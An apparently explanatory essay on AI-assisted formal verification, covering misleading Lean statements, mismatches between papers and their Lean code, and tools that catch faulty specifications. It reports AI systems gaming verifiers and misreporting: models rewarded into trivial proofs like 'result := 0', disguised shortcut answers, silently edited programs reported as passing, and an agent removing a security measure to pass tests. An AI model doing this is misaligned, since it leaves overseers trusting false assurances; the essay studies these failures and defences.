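This is good evidence against some errors. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and the proof should have failed. But if a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would only become weaker, and the proof would still succeed. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, and it lacks even this partial test because nobody has a proof of the conjecture.

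### Six kernels and a misleading Goldbach conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In December, *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gave a deliberately misleading version for even numbers from 6 up, with odd primes p and q.

The correct version requires p + q = n. Karazoupis instead required p + q − n = 0. The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so the altered version only requires p + q to be at most n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every target. For n = 20, Lean computes 6 − 20 as 0, so the condition holds.

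Karazoupis submitted the theorem to Comparator Live, which reported that all six of its kernel checks had accepted it. The theorem used no extra axioms and had no gaps. Karazoupis then used ordinary integer arithmetic to check the sum of the pair 3 and 3 against 999,998 targets. The sum matched only one target, 6.

The outcome was predictable because Comparator needs a statement that the user already trusts, and Karazoupis supplied the misleading one. Karazoupis also states that the experiment refutes neither Goldbach's conjecture nor the soundness of the kernels. But it clearly shows that extra kernels add no protection against this kind of fault. Different kernels may have different bugs, but all six worked from the same statement, so they all shared its error.

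In a file this short, a reader can spot the subtraction sign. Karazoupis worries that in a proof with millions of lines, one altered relation might escape notice. The worry is reasonable, but the altered relation could change what the theorem means only if it were in the final statement or in a definition that the statement uses.

### Lean code that does not match the paper

Code can fail to match a paper's claims even when nobody is trying to mislead. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code in the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formalisations were still incomplete.

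Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. But the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper rather than the conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result in its own right. Among the papers with Lean code, about one in eight is known to have a main theorem that Lean did not check. The true figure could be higher, because nobody had systematically compared the other papers with their Lean code when Buzzard wrote.

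In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman admits that he believes results Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". For paper 194, Lean's verification covers only the corollary.

Artificial Wasteland found the same problem on a smaller scale when it audited its own website. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its Lean files, but thirteen statements on its pages claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected them.

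A larger case involves autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate ordinary-language mathematics into a formal language. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes reactions from a Lean forum. Jack McCarthy examined one book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry material and found that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. Meta did check whether the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems. The quoted comments cover at most two of the 26 books, so they don't establish how accurate the rest were.

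### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether their solutions always stay smooth or can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can break down, and released it as a paper and in Lean.

People first disagreed about which problem the proof should have solved. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that contains the Lean code, identifies its main theorems with alternatives C and D of the official problem, which both allow an external force to act on the fluid. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026) reports that most experts wanted an answer without such a force, and that OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived one. Three mathematicians have since proved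 that the method cannot work without it. The mathematician Luis Silvestre says "the most important problem is unsolved," but agrees that OpenAI settled the official problem.

Howlett calls this a loophole that the model exploited, but it only loosely fits the definition of specification gaming, which is satisfying the letter of a specification while missing its purpose. Charles Fefferman wrote the option into the official statement in 2000, and the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent years developing the approach. Córdoba also defends it, because every known fluid is subject to some external force. The weakness was in a specification that people wrote, and no translation into Lean could have fixed it.

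Bastounis and colleagues also object that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, distinguishes translating statements, where faithfulness is the hard part, from translating proofs. If the statement is faithful, any proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem, but that proof may have little to do with the one on paper.

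Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate a wrong proof of a true statement into Lean. The statement was that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is incorrect because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, so Lean's approval was not evidence that the argument they had supplied was correct.

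One mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean formalization is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns an operation that undoes a derivative of a function F, and it bounds the result and its first m derivatives in terms of the derivatives of F. The paper uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, whereas the closest Lean theorem uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up F:

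1. Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave of frequency k by a factor of about k, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by another kᵐ.
2. If m + 4 derivatives of F are under control, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Each one therefore contributes at most about kᵐ⁺¹/kᵐ⁺⁴, or 1/k³.
3. In two dimensions, the total is finite if the contributions shrink faster than 1/k². So 1/k³ is enough, and the paper stops there.
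4. The Lean proof uses a library of results built around 1/k⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

The Lean theorem is weaker because it requires more information about F to reach the same kind of conclusion. F is smooth, so the extra derivative always exists, but Lean has not checked the paper's sharper bound.

The other mismatch is in the part of the proof that shows that two solutions must be identical. The paper bounds a quantity involving pressure using only the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. Neither bound is simply a weaker form of the other. The paper also cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses an easier theorem instead.

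The team accepts that the Lean code establishes the main theorem and takes no position on whether the written proof is correct. Some coverage went further, including Reed's (2026) news story for El-Balad.com, which had "proof error" in the headline. But Reed also quotes Hansen, one of the team's three members, as saying, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong." Hansen thinks it entirely possible that both the written and Lean versions are valid.

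OpenAI does not appear to have published a technical reply. It could point out that its repository promises formalisations of the "results" in the paper, which is accurate if "results" means the main theorems but not if it also means every lemma. The mismatch matters most to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse its lemmas. They still need referees, and Circelli objects that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review".

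### Can any program translate faithfully every time?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomial equations, each involving a number n and at least nine other unknowns. The textbook's author picks one equation and defines N as the smallest n for which it has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

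The algebra is trivial, but the sentence makes sense only if N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, the author has defined nothing, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the sentence. The theorem shows that no algorithm can always tell which case it faces:

1. For any computer program, mathematicians can construct an equation of this kind that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. This follows from the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem.
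2. For that equation, N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. No algorithm can decide this for every program. Even a hypothetical device that could tell whether a program stops on any given input would not be enough, because there are infinitely many inputs to ask about.

More complicated definitions can make the problem arbitrarily hard on a standard ranking of unsolvable problems. The team therefore describes faithful autoformalisation as "harder than any computational problem".

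Lean's library conventions can hide the difficulty. For example, the equation x + y = n always has a solution, x = n and y = 0, so N does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets N to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra without indicating that the original sentence was meaningless.

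The theorem is correct, but the slogan suggests a bigger problem than most readers will face. The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible text and always either translates faithfully or correctly refuses. A translator could still sometimes answer "I don't know", or add the explicit assumption that N exists. The theorem also does not show that any particular translation is wrong or impossible to check. Mathematicians normally prove that the objects they define exist. If a computer can simulate a human's reasoning, the same limit applies to human translators.

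The team's evidence about Navier–Stokes does not depend on the theorem either. The mismatches came from ordinary choices about how to prove a bound, and people can find them by comparing the two texts. When the team asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two bounds, it described the mismatch in under four minutes.

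## What changes when one AI writes both the specification and the proof?

The mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof were found because there was a paper to compare with the Lean code. AI-written software often has no comparable document. Someone types a short request, and a model writes the specification, the program and the proof.

Suppose a bank wants a program that lets customers withdraw up to 500 a day. One person writes the specification and allows 500 or less. Another writes the program and mistakenly allows only amounts below 500. The proof fails for a withdrawal of exactly 500, so the two discover that they disagree. If one AI writes both and makes the same mistake in each, the proof succeeds and nobody learns of the error.

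Spec-proof collusion occurs when a specification and a proof are consistent with each other and an error goes unnoticed because the same author wrote both. The term does not imply intent. The author may have misunderstood the request, tried several specifications and kept the one that passed, or deliberately written a misleading one. There is good evidence for misunderstanding and selection, although much of it is indirect, and almost none for deliberate deception.

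### Misreading the request twice

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI coding agents wrote in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada that is designed for verification. The software included FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. One FrodoKEM routine packs a message into a list of numbers. The agent's version always put two bits into each number, which is correct for the smallest variant of FrodoKEM but wrong for the larger ones. The prover accepted the code anyway. The error surfaced only when tests compared the output for the larger variants with known correct answers, which the agent had not written.

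Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how easily a faulty program misleads a model that is writing a specification for it. They gave three models the text of programming-contest problems and 903 incorrect C programs written by people, without telling the models about the errors. The models had to write a specification for each program, and a faithful specification should have made the verifier reject the program.

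The models produced 1,730 specifications with valid syntax. In 185 cases, or 11%, the verifier accepted the faulty program. Of those specifications, 111 described what the program did instead of what the problem asked for, and the other 74 were too weak to expose the error. These labels are approximate, because the team assigned them by running tests that agreed only moderately with human judgement. Rejection was not a reliable sign of a good specification either, since only about a quarter of the 2,709 attempts produced one that the team classed as correct.

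The models in that experiment were copying other people's mistakes, but Konstantinou (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, studied models that write code and then write tests for it. Tests written after faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, only about 3% of the tests failed on the bug and passed on the corrected version. Like a formal specification, a test states what the program should do, and seeing the code first evidently makes models worse at stating it.

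### Keeping whatever passes

Even an author who understands the request can end up with a bad specification by retrying after each failure. In an invented example, an AI drafts specifications for 1,000 tasks, and 20% of them are weak. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so it finds proofs for 95% of them but only 50% of the faithful ones. Wherever it fails, it redrafts the specification once and tries again. Half of the redrafts are weak.

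| | Weak | Faithful | Share that is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Proved on the first attempt | 190 | 400 | 32% |
| Redrafts of the 410 failures | 205 | 205 | 50% |
| Redrafts that it proves | 195 | 103 | 66% |
| Everything proved | 385 | 503 | 43% |

The number of tasks with a proof rises from 590 to about 887, but nearly two thirds of the additional proofs are for weak specifications, so counting only proofs overstates the improvement.

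The weak share rises because the author responds to a failed proof by writing a weaker specification. If only 20% of the redrafts were weak, as in the first round, the weak share of everything proved would stay at 32%. An AI that writes only the proof can't weaken the specification, because it is fixed.

How often models respond this way is unclear. Wang and colleagues also tried a workflow with up to three rounds of repair, which raised the number of correct specifications for faulty programs from 676 to 799 across the three models. But the numbers of wrong, misled and weak specifications did not consistently fall, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. In this workflow, a model acting as a judge could accept a specification even if verification failed. A workflow that continues until it has a proof puts more pressure on the author to weaken the specification.

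### Training against a verifier

Reinforcement learning can turn this kind of selection into a habit, because it strengthens whatever behaviour led the verifier to accept an output.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to complete Dafny programs. The specifications came from a benchmark based on programming problems. The model made eight attempts at each task, earning a reward for programs that Dafny verified and partial credit for those that compiled but failed verification. The average reward on tasks held back from training rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

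Tan then looked at the model's answers to five tasks that the training run had logged. They had become short and repetitive. One task, about packing cowbells, had a specification that required only a result of at least zero, and the model's whole program was:

```
result := 0;
```

Another task asked how much of a farm remained after some of the land had been used. Its specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model wrote a program that only called that function. This is less harmful than returning zero, because the program gives the right answer if the helper is right. But if the helper is wrong, the program is wrong in the same way, and the proof still succeeds.

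Five tasks are too few to say how much of the increase came from such shortcuts. To clean up the data, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of them. On this set, the held-out reward reached only 24.7% and later fell to 9.7%. The lower reward is consistent with weak specifications having inflated the earlier score, but the filter also removed easy tasks, which would lower the reward too.

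Tan next trained a larger, 30-billion-parameter model that could read Dafny's error messages and make up to four attempts. It also lost reward if it changed the specification or used a command that bypasses verification. The share of held-out tasks it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Since the model, the number of attempts and the reward all changed together, the result does not show which of them helped.

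*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, though it involves logic puzzles rather than verified programs. The researchers gave models descriptions of trains, some of which travel east, and asked for a rule that explains which ones do. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. Such a list passes the ordinary verifier because it puts every train in the right group.

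To detect the shortcut, the team renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the change, but a list of names does not. Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles:

| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo 3, 7B and 32B | 0 |
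| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral 3 | 0 |

Most of the shortcuts were on the harder puzzles. Helff and colleagues blame reinforcement learning against automatic verifiers for the shortcuts, since none of the models without that training took any. The table alone can't establish this, because the two OLMo 3 models had such training and took no shortcuts either, and the team had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

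In a more convincing, controlled experiment, the team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the verifier. With the ordinary verifier, the model's reward began to diverge from its score on the renamed puzzles about halfway through training, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With a verifier that used renamed puzzles throughout, the gap stayed near zero. The stricter verifier therefore prevented the behaviour, at least in a domain where someone could work out exactly what the ordinary verifier was missing.

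Researchers normally know only the verifier's score, not the true quality of an answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured both by having a small model explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request. True quality could be measured because a program can calculate exactly which facts determined such a decision. One deliberately lenient verifier checked only that the facts the model cited were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant extras. Training the model against this verifier brought the verifier's score to 0.940, while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one late example, the model cited eight facts where three were enough. When the team trained the same model on the exact measure instead, true quality rose to 0.871.

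In all three of these studies, someone else set the standard and the model learned to exploit its gaps. A model that writes its own standard can create the gaps itself. The closest evidence is again about tests. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez (2026) uses the term "permissiveness collapse" for a problem that arises when developers train one model to write both code and tests and reward it for passing, which makes trivial tests earn the most. Nunez instead rewards a test only if it helps to separate good programs from bad ones, as judged by known correct answers. *Code-A1* (2026) trains separate models to write the code and the tests. For comparison, it also trains a single model to do both, without letting it see its code while it writes tests.

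### Changing the program instead

The author of a proof can also make it succeed by changing the program. Two formal-verification researchers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately flawed insertion sort and asked for a property-based test, which checks a general claim on many generated inputs. Gemini wrote the test but also corrected the sorting program, then ran the test on the corrected version and reported that it had passed. The report was true of the new program, but the researchers couldn't use it to judge the original.

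The same thing can happen with proofs. *DafnyPro* (2026) shows a model that was supposed to add only loop invariants to a Dafny program but also changed the line `b := a+1` to `b := a`. DafnyPro compares the program before and after to catch such edits.

Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, asked models to supply what the verifier VeriFast needed to check 303 C functions. The models preserved the source code's behaviour in 91% of cases and the meaning of the functions' input and output conditions in 92%. Comparing files, as DafnyPro does, is an easy precaution against unwanted changes if a person wrote the original program, but if the AI wrote it too, there may be no original to compare with.

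### Is any of this deliberate?

No experiment described here shows a model writing a misleading specification to deceive someone. The nearest thing is a variant of the train shortcut, in which GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list of names as a rule, so that it looked like a proper answer. Helff and colleagues see this as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut, but it could equally result from the instructions, which asked for a rule. They acknowledge that their method cannot show whether the model reasoned explicitly about the shortcut.

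Other shortcuts were completely open, such as a program consisting only of `result := 0`. To establish deception, researchers would need evidence that a model understood the request, knew its specification didn't match, and chose that specification to mislead the reader. One example would be a model that wrote faithful specifications only when it expected someone to check them. None of these studies looked for such evidence, so its absence is not very reassuring.

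The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions can prevent a misunderstanding but have little effect on selection, which has to be addressed by changing what earns a reward and who may edit the specification. Neither remedy would stop an author who intended to mislead.

### Giving the two jobs to separate agents

The obvious precaution is to have one agent write the specification and another write the program and proof, as in the bank example. *SWE-Proof* (2026) remarks that a specification that verifies its own reference implementation "has established almost nothing". If two agents interpret the request without seeing each other's work, a successful proof at least means that their readings matched. Some tools that look for faulty specifications use this idea. *SpecGuard* (2026), for instance, generates one set of formal constraints from the task description and another from its tests,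 and keeps the two apart.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested such an arrangement with 96 descriptions of clinical trials. One agent turned the numerical entry requirements, such as limits on age or body mass index, into a Dafny specification. Another wrote a program to decide who was eligible, and Dafny checked whether the program always gave the same answer as the specification. The second agent knew the names and types of the variables but not the limits the first had chosen.

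In a preliminary version, both agents received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. Dafny accepted 50 of 52 programs on the first attempt, but the agents had no opportunity to disagree about what the text meant. When two sessions of the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, each read the original text, they agreed on only 59.3% of the documents. Separate reading therefore exposed many differences that the shared list would have hidden, without requiring a second model.

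Some of those differences came from the design. Maji told the agent writing the specification to read literally and the other to work out what the trial's authors intended. Maji also had no correct answers to compare with, so a disagreement might mean that either agent was wrong, or both. The agents agreed less often when there was more to formalise. They agreed on 79% of specifications with up to three conditions, but on only 15% of those with eight or more, or two documents out of 13. A person would have to settle nearly all of the complicated cases, which are the ones where help would be most welcome.

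Pairs of different models agreed less often than GPT-4.1 mini did with itself:

| Wrote the specification | Wrote the program | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 59.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | 34.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | 14.3% |

Two sessions of one model may agree because both are right or because both make the same error, so the table can't be read as a ranking from best to worst. The newest pair contradicted each other on 43% of the documents, more often than they agreed, and those contradictions could be useful warnings or false alarms.

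One of the agreements was not genuine. GPT-4.1 nano found no numerical limits in the text, wrote a comment to that effect, and produced a program that called the other agent's specification to get the answer. Dafny accepted the program because it was checking that specification against itself. Maji found the case by searching the programs for such calls, but that search would miss less direct copying.

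### Different models, similar mistakes

Separate agents may still make the same mistakes, particularly if they learned from much the same text. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

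*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-defence experiment with AI. The 48 programs came from five coding tools, many different models and three programming languages. On a million random inputs, 27 of the programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. Many programs made the same geometrical error. The task called for the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger.

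Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs, one of which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting did not remove the shared error, and at the 95th percentile, groups of three still failed 419 times, compared with 429 for single programs.

Mixing models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs by twelve models, most of them older or small, on 224 problems. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% when the programs came from different models. But the best pairing of models was slightly less reliable than the best single model.

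These experiments concern programs, but *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found even less benefit from combining models to write specifications. In one part of a Lean benchmark, Claude wrote specifications equivalent to the reference version for 61 tasks. Including attempts by GPT-5.4 and Kimi raised the total to only 65.

A different model might be a more useful reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its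 own work in a new session.

On this evidence, separating what each agent can see should come first. Starting a new session is easy and prevents an agent from copying its own program into its specification. Using a second model adds some protection if it is strong enough, though less than one might expect from a different model.

Separation also works only if the agents cannot retry until they agree. Maji allowed one attempt per document. If a developer sends every disagreement back for another draft and keeps the first pair that passes, the process again favours weak specifications, even with two authors. One defence is to fix the specification before the search for a proof begins. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), a system that generates code and proofs in Rocq, rejects any result that changes the specification. Because a fixed specification can still have gaps, the system also checks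 for five kinds of vacuous proof, including one that relies on a condition that is always false.

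## Can a faulty specification be caught automatically?

Fixing a specification before the proof search begins helps only if the specification is good. The theorem by Bastounis and colleagues rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but a tool can still catch many bad translations. Existing tools compare a specification with tests, altered programs, expected consequences or a second specification.

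### Testing a specification on known answers

Developers can test a specification much as they would test a program, by checking that it accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Suppose the specification of `larger` lacks the clause that requires the result to equal a or b. For the inputs 2 and 3, it correctly accepts 3 and rejects 1, but it also accepts 4. A tester who tries only 3 and 1 will not notice the missing clause.

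Wrong outputs that make good tests are hard to invent. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) takes them from Codeforces, a programming-contest website where participants try to break one another's solutions, and turns 581 contest problems into specification-writing tasks for Verus. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the tests had included only valid inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. So on about 19% of the tasks, its specification accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs but also accepted something it should have rejected.

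Verina, a benchmark of 189 Lean tasks, originally had an average of about 13 wrong outputs per task as tests. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised that average to about 1,114. They had a model write incorrect programs that satisfied another model's flawed specification, and added the programs' outputs to the tests. GPT-5.5's score for specifications fell from 68.8% to 44.4%, while its score for programs fell less, from 96.8% to 86.2%.

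*SpecGuard*, a newer paper, reports a much better result on Verina, with Lean proving 180 of 187 AI-written specifications equivalent to the human-written references. The two results are not directly comparable because Bai and colleagues scored a single attempt per task, whereas SpecGuard's agents can revise their work using Lean's error messages. Current agents can evidently write good specifications for short, competition-style problems, but a sparse set of tests is a poor way to check whether a specification is good.

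To measure what tests miss, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, started from 395 Verus specifications that were equivalent to their references and changed them in known ways:

| Effect of the change | Changed specifications | Caught by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes some valid inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Admits some invalid inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Admits some wrong outputs | 415 | 334 |
| Excludes some correct outputs | 72 | 0 |

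The tests caught none of the last group, the specifications that wrongly rule out some correct answers, because every correct output in the tests came from one reference program. These specifications still accept that program's answers. This error is less dangerous because it makes the verifier reject good programs instead of accepting bad ones.

Tasks with several correct answers also cause false alarms. A tool may create a "wrong" output by altering a correct one, and *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) points out that the result may be another correct answer. A good specification then fails the test because it accepts that answer.

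### Changing the program to see whether the proof still passes

In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to the program and runs the verifier on each changed version, or mutant. If the verifier accepts a mutant that behaves differently from the original, the specification allows both behaviours.

The Dafny method `Larger` returns b if a ≤ b and a otherwise. The table shows the results of checking four mutants of `Larger` against the first two clauses of the method's specification and against the full specification.

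| Mutant | Two clauses | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a if a ≤ b, otherwise b | Rejected | Rejected |
| Always returns 0 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Returns b + 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise a | Accepted | Rejected |
| Returns b if a < b, otherwise a | Accepted | Accepted |

The mutant with b + 1 exposes the missing clause. For the inputs 2 and 3, the original returns 3 and the mutant returns 4, and the two-clause specification accepts both. The mutant with < in place of ≤ also passes, but that doesn't indicate a fault in the specification, because the mutant takes a different branch only when a equals b, and both branches then return the same number. A mutation tool therefore has to run the surviving mutants and look for an input on which their output differs from the original's.

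*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this and saves the mutant and the input as a certificate that anyone can recheck with Dafny. One benchmark task asks how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is too long. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462. A mutant that always returns 0 also satisfies the specification, which requires only that the result be at least zero.

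The benchmark, VeriEquivBench, had labelled that specification strong. Its labels came from prompting a language model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. Silva and colleagues showed that, among files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong allow more than one output. People assigned the labels in another benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, and the certificates contradicted only 20 of 218.

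A specification that allows several outputs can be correct. If the task is to return any position at which a word occurs, a specification that allows only one position is too strict. The certificate shows that the specification allows several outputs, but somebody still has to decide whether it should.

Mutation also exposes gaps in the specifications of larger systems. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests, and the proof still passed. Developers can also use real mistakes as mutants. The Signal project, for example, reinserts historical bugs.

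Some tools reduce this to a score, the share of mutants that the verifier rejects. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a program that swaps the case of a letter. An exact specification scored 0.94, and a faulty one scored 0.36. An empty specification, which requires nothing, still scored 0.09 because the verifier could not prove an unrelated range check in one mutant. The scores put the three specifications in the right order, but an author cannot tell from them what to fix.

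### Proving expected consequences

An author can also check a specification without a program, by proving things that ought to follow from it. For example, the larger of a and a should be a. The full specification implies this, because the result must equal one of the inputs and both are a. The two-clause version implies only that the result is at least a, so the proof fails and the author learns that something is missing. A specification of the smaller number would also pass this check, so the author needs to prove a further consequence that rules it out, such as "the larger of 2 and 3 is 3".

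DafnyCert automates one very general consequence, that any two results allowed for the same input are equal. For `Larger`, suppose r and s both meet the full specification:

1. If both equal a, or both equal b, they are equal.
2. Otherwise, one equals a and the other equals b. Say r = a and s = b.
3. Every result is at least b, so a ≥ b. Every result is also at least a, so b ≥ a.
4. Therefore a = b, and r and s are equal again.

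The proof that the specification allows exactly one result fails if there are only two clauses, because they allow both 3 and 4 for the inputs 2 and 3. But a specification for the smaller number also allows exactly one result, so passing this check doesn't show that the author specified the right function.

A tool can test whether a specification's assumptions contradict one another by running the verifier with False as a goal. If the proof succeeds, they do, and the specification is vacuous. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case from the benchmark FaithformBench that this check could catch. Researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately wrong step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false step becomes provable.

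Even if the verifier fails to prove False from the assumptions, they may still conflict, because verifiers miss some proofs. A single input that meets all the assumptions shows that they don't conflict. The check takes little effort but finds only extreme faults. In VerusEval, Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 specifications that had passed verification. They found 104 whose assumptions no input could meet or whose requirements every output met, while their tests of inputs and outputs flagged 1,672.

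### Comparing two specifications

If two people or models write specifications for the same task, a proof assistant can try to prove them equivalent. Unlike a set of tests, such a proof covers every input. The benchmark *CLEVER* (2025) uses this method on 161 programming problems. A model writes a specification in Lean and must prove it equivalent to a hidden reference written by a person. The model must then write a program and prove that it meets the reference.

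In CLEVER's original evaluation, no system completed more than one of the 161 tasks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* tested newer agents with more time and better tools, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59. Much of the remaining difficulty came from the benchmark itself. The paper reports arguable errors in 80 of the reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings.

Fifteen of the references mistakenly use "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For `larger`, the same mistake would produce "a ≤ b and the result is b", which no program can satisfy when a is greater than b. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy them, so any two that no program can satisfy are equivalent. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

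Another 13 tasks had descriptions with more than one reasonable reading. A model failed if its specification followed a different reading from the reference, although neither specification was wrong. A failed equivalence proof is also weak evidence by itself, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

Automated testing is much faster than equivalence checking but seems to find fewer errors. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that testing found 13 faulty references in Verina in nine minutes, while equivalence checking took about eight hours and helped bring the total to 16. In CLEVER, testing alone found 18 faulty references, less than a quarter of the number found by the later audit.

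### Proving that a task is broken

SpecGuard compares a programming task's description with its tests before an agent starts work. If the two conflict, an agent may cheat to make the tests pass. In one example, a faulty test contradicted a request to keep a security measure that resets a user's session identifier. The agent removed the measure and reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard works in three steps:

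1. One agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a Lean function.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting them.
3. A third agent connects the two, and Lean checks whether the function fails any of the tests. If it does, Lean's proof shows that no program can both behave like the function and pass the tests.

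The team altered the tests of 349 real programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the conflicts and proved 51.1%. Claude Fable 5 detected the most, 72.8%.

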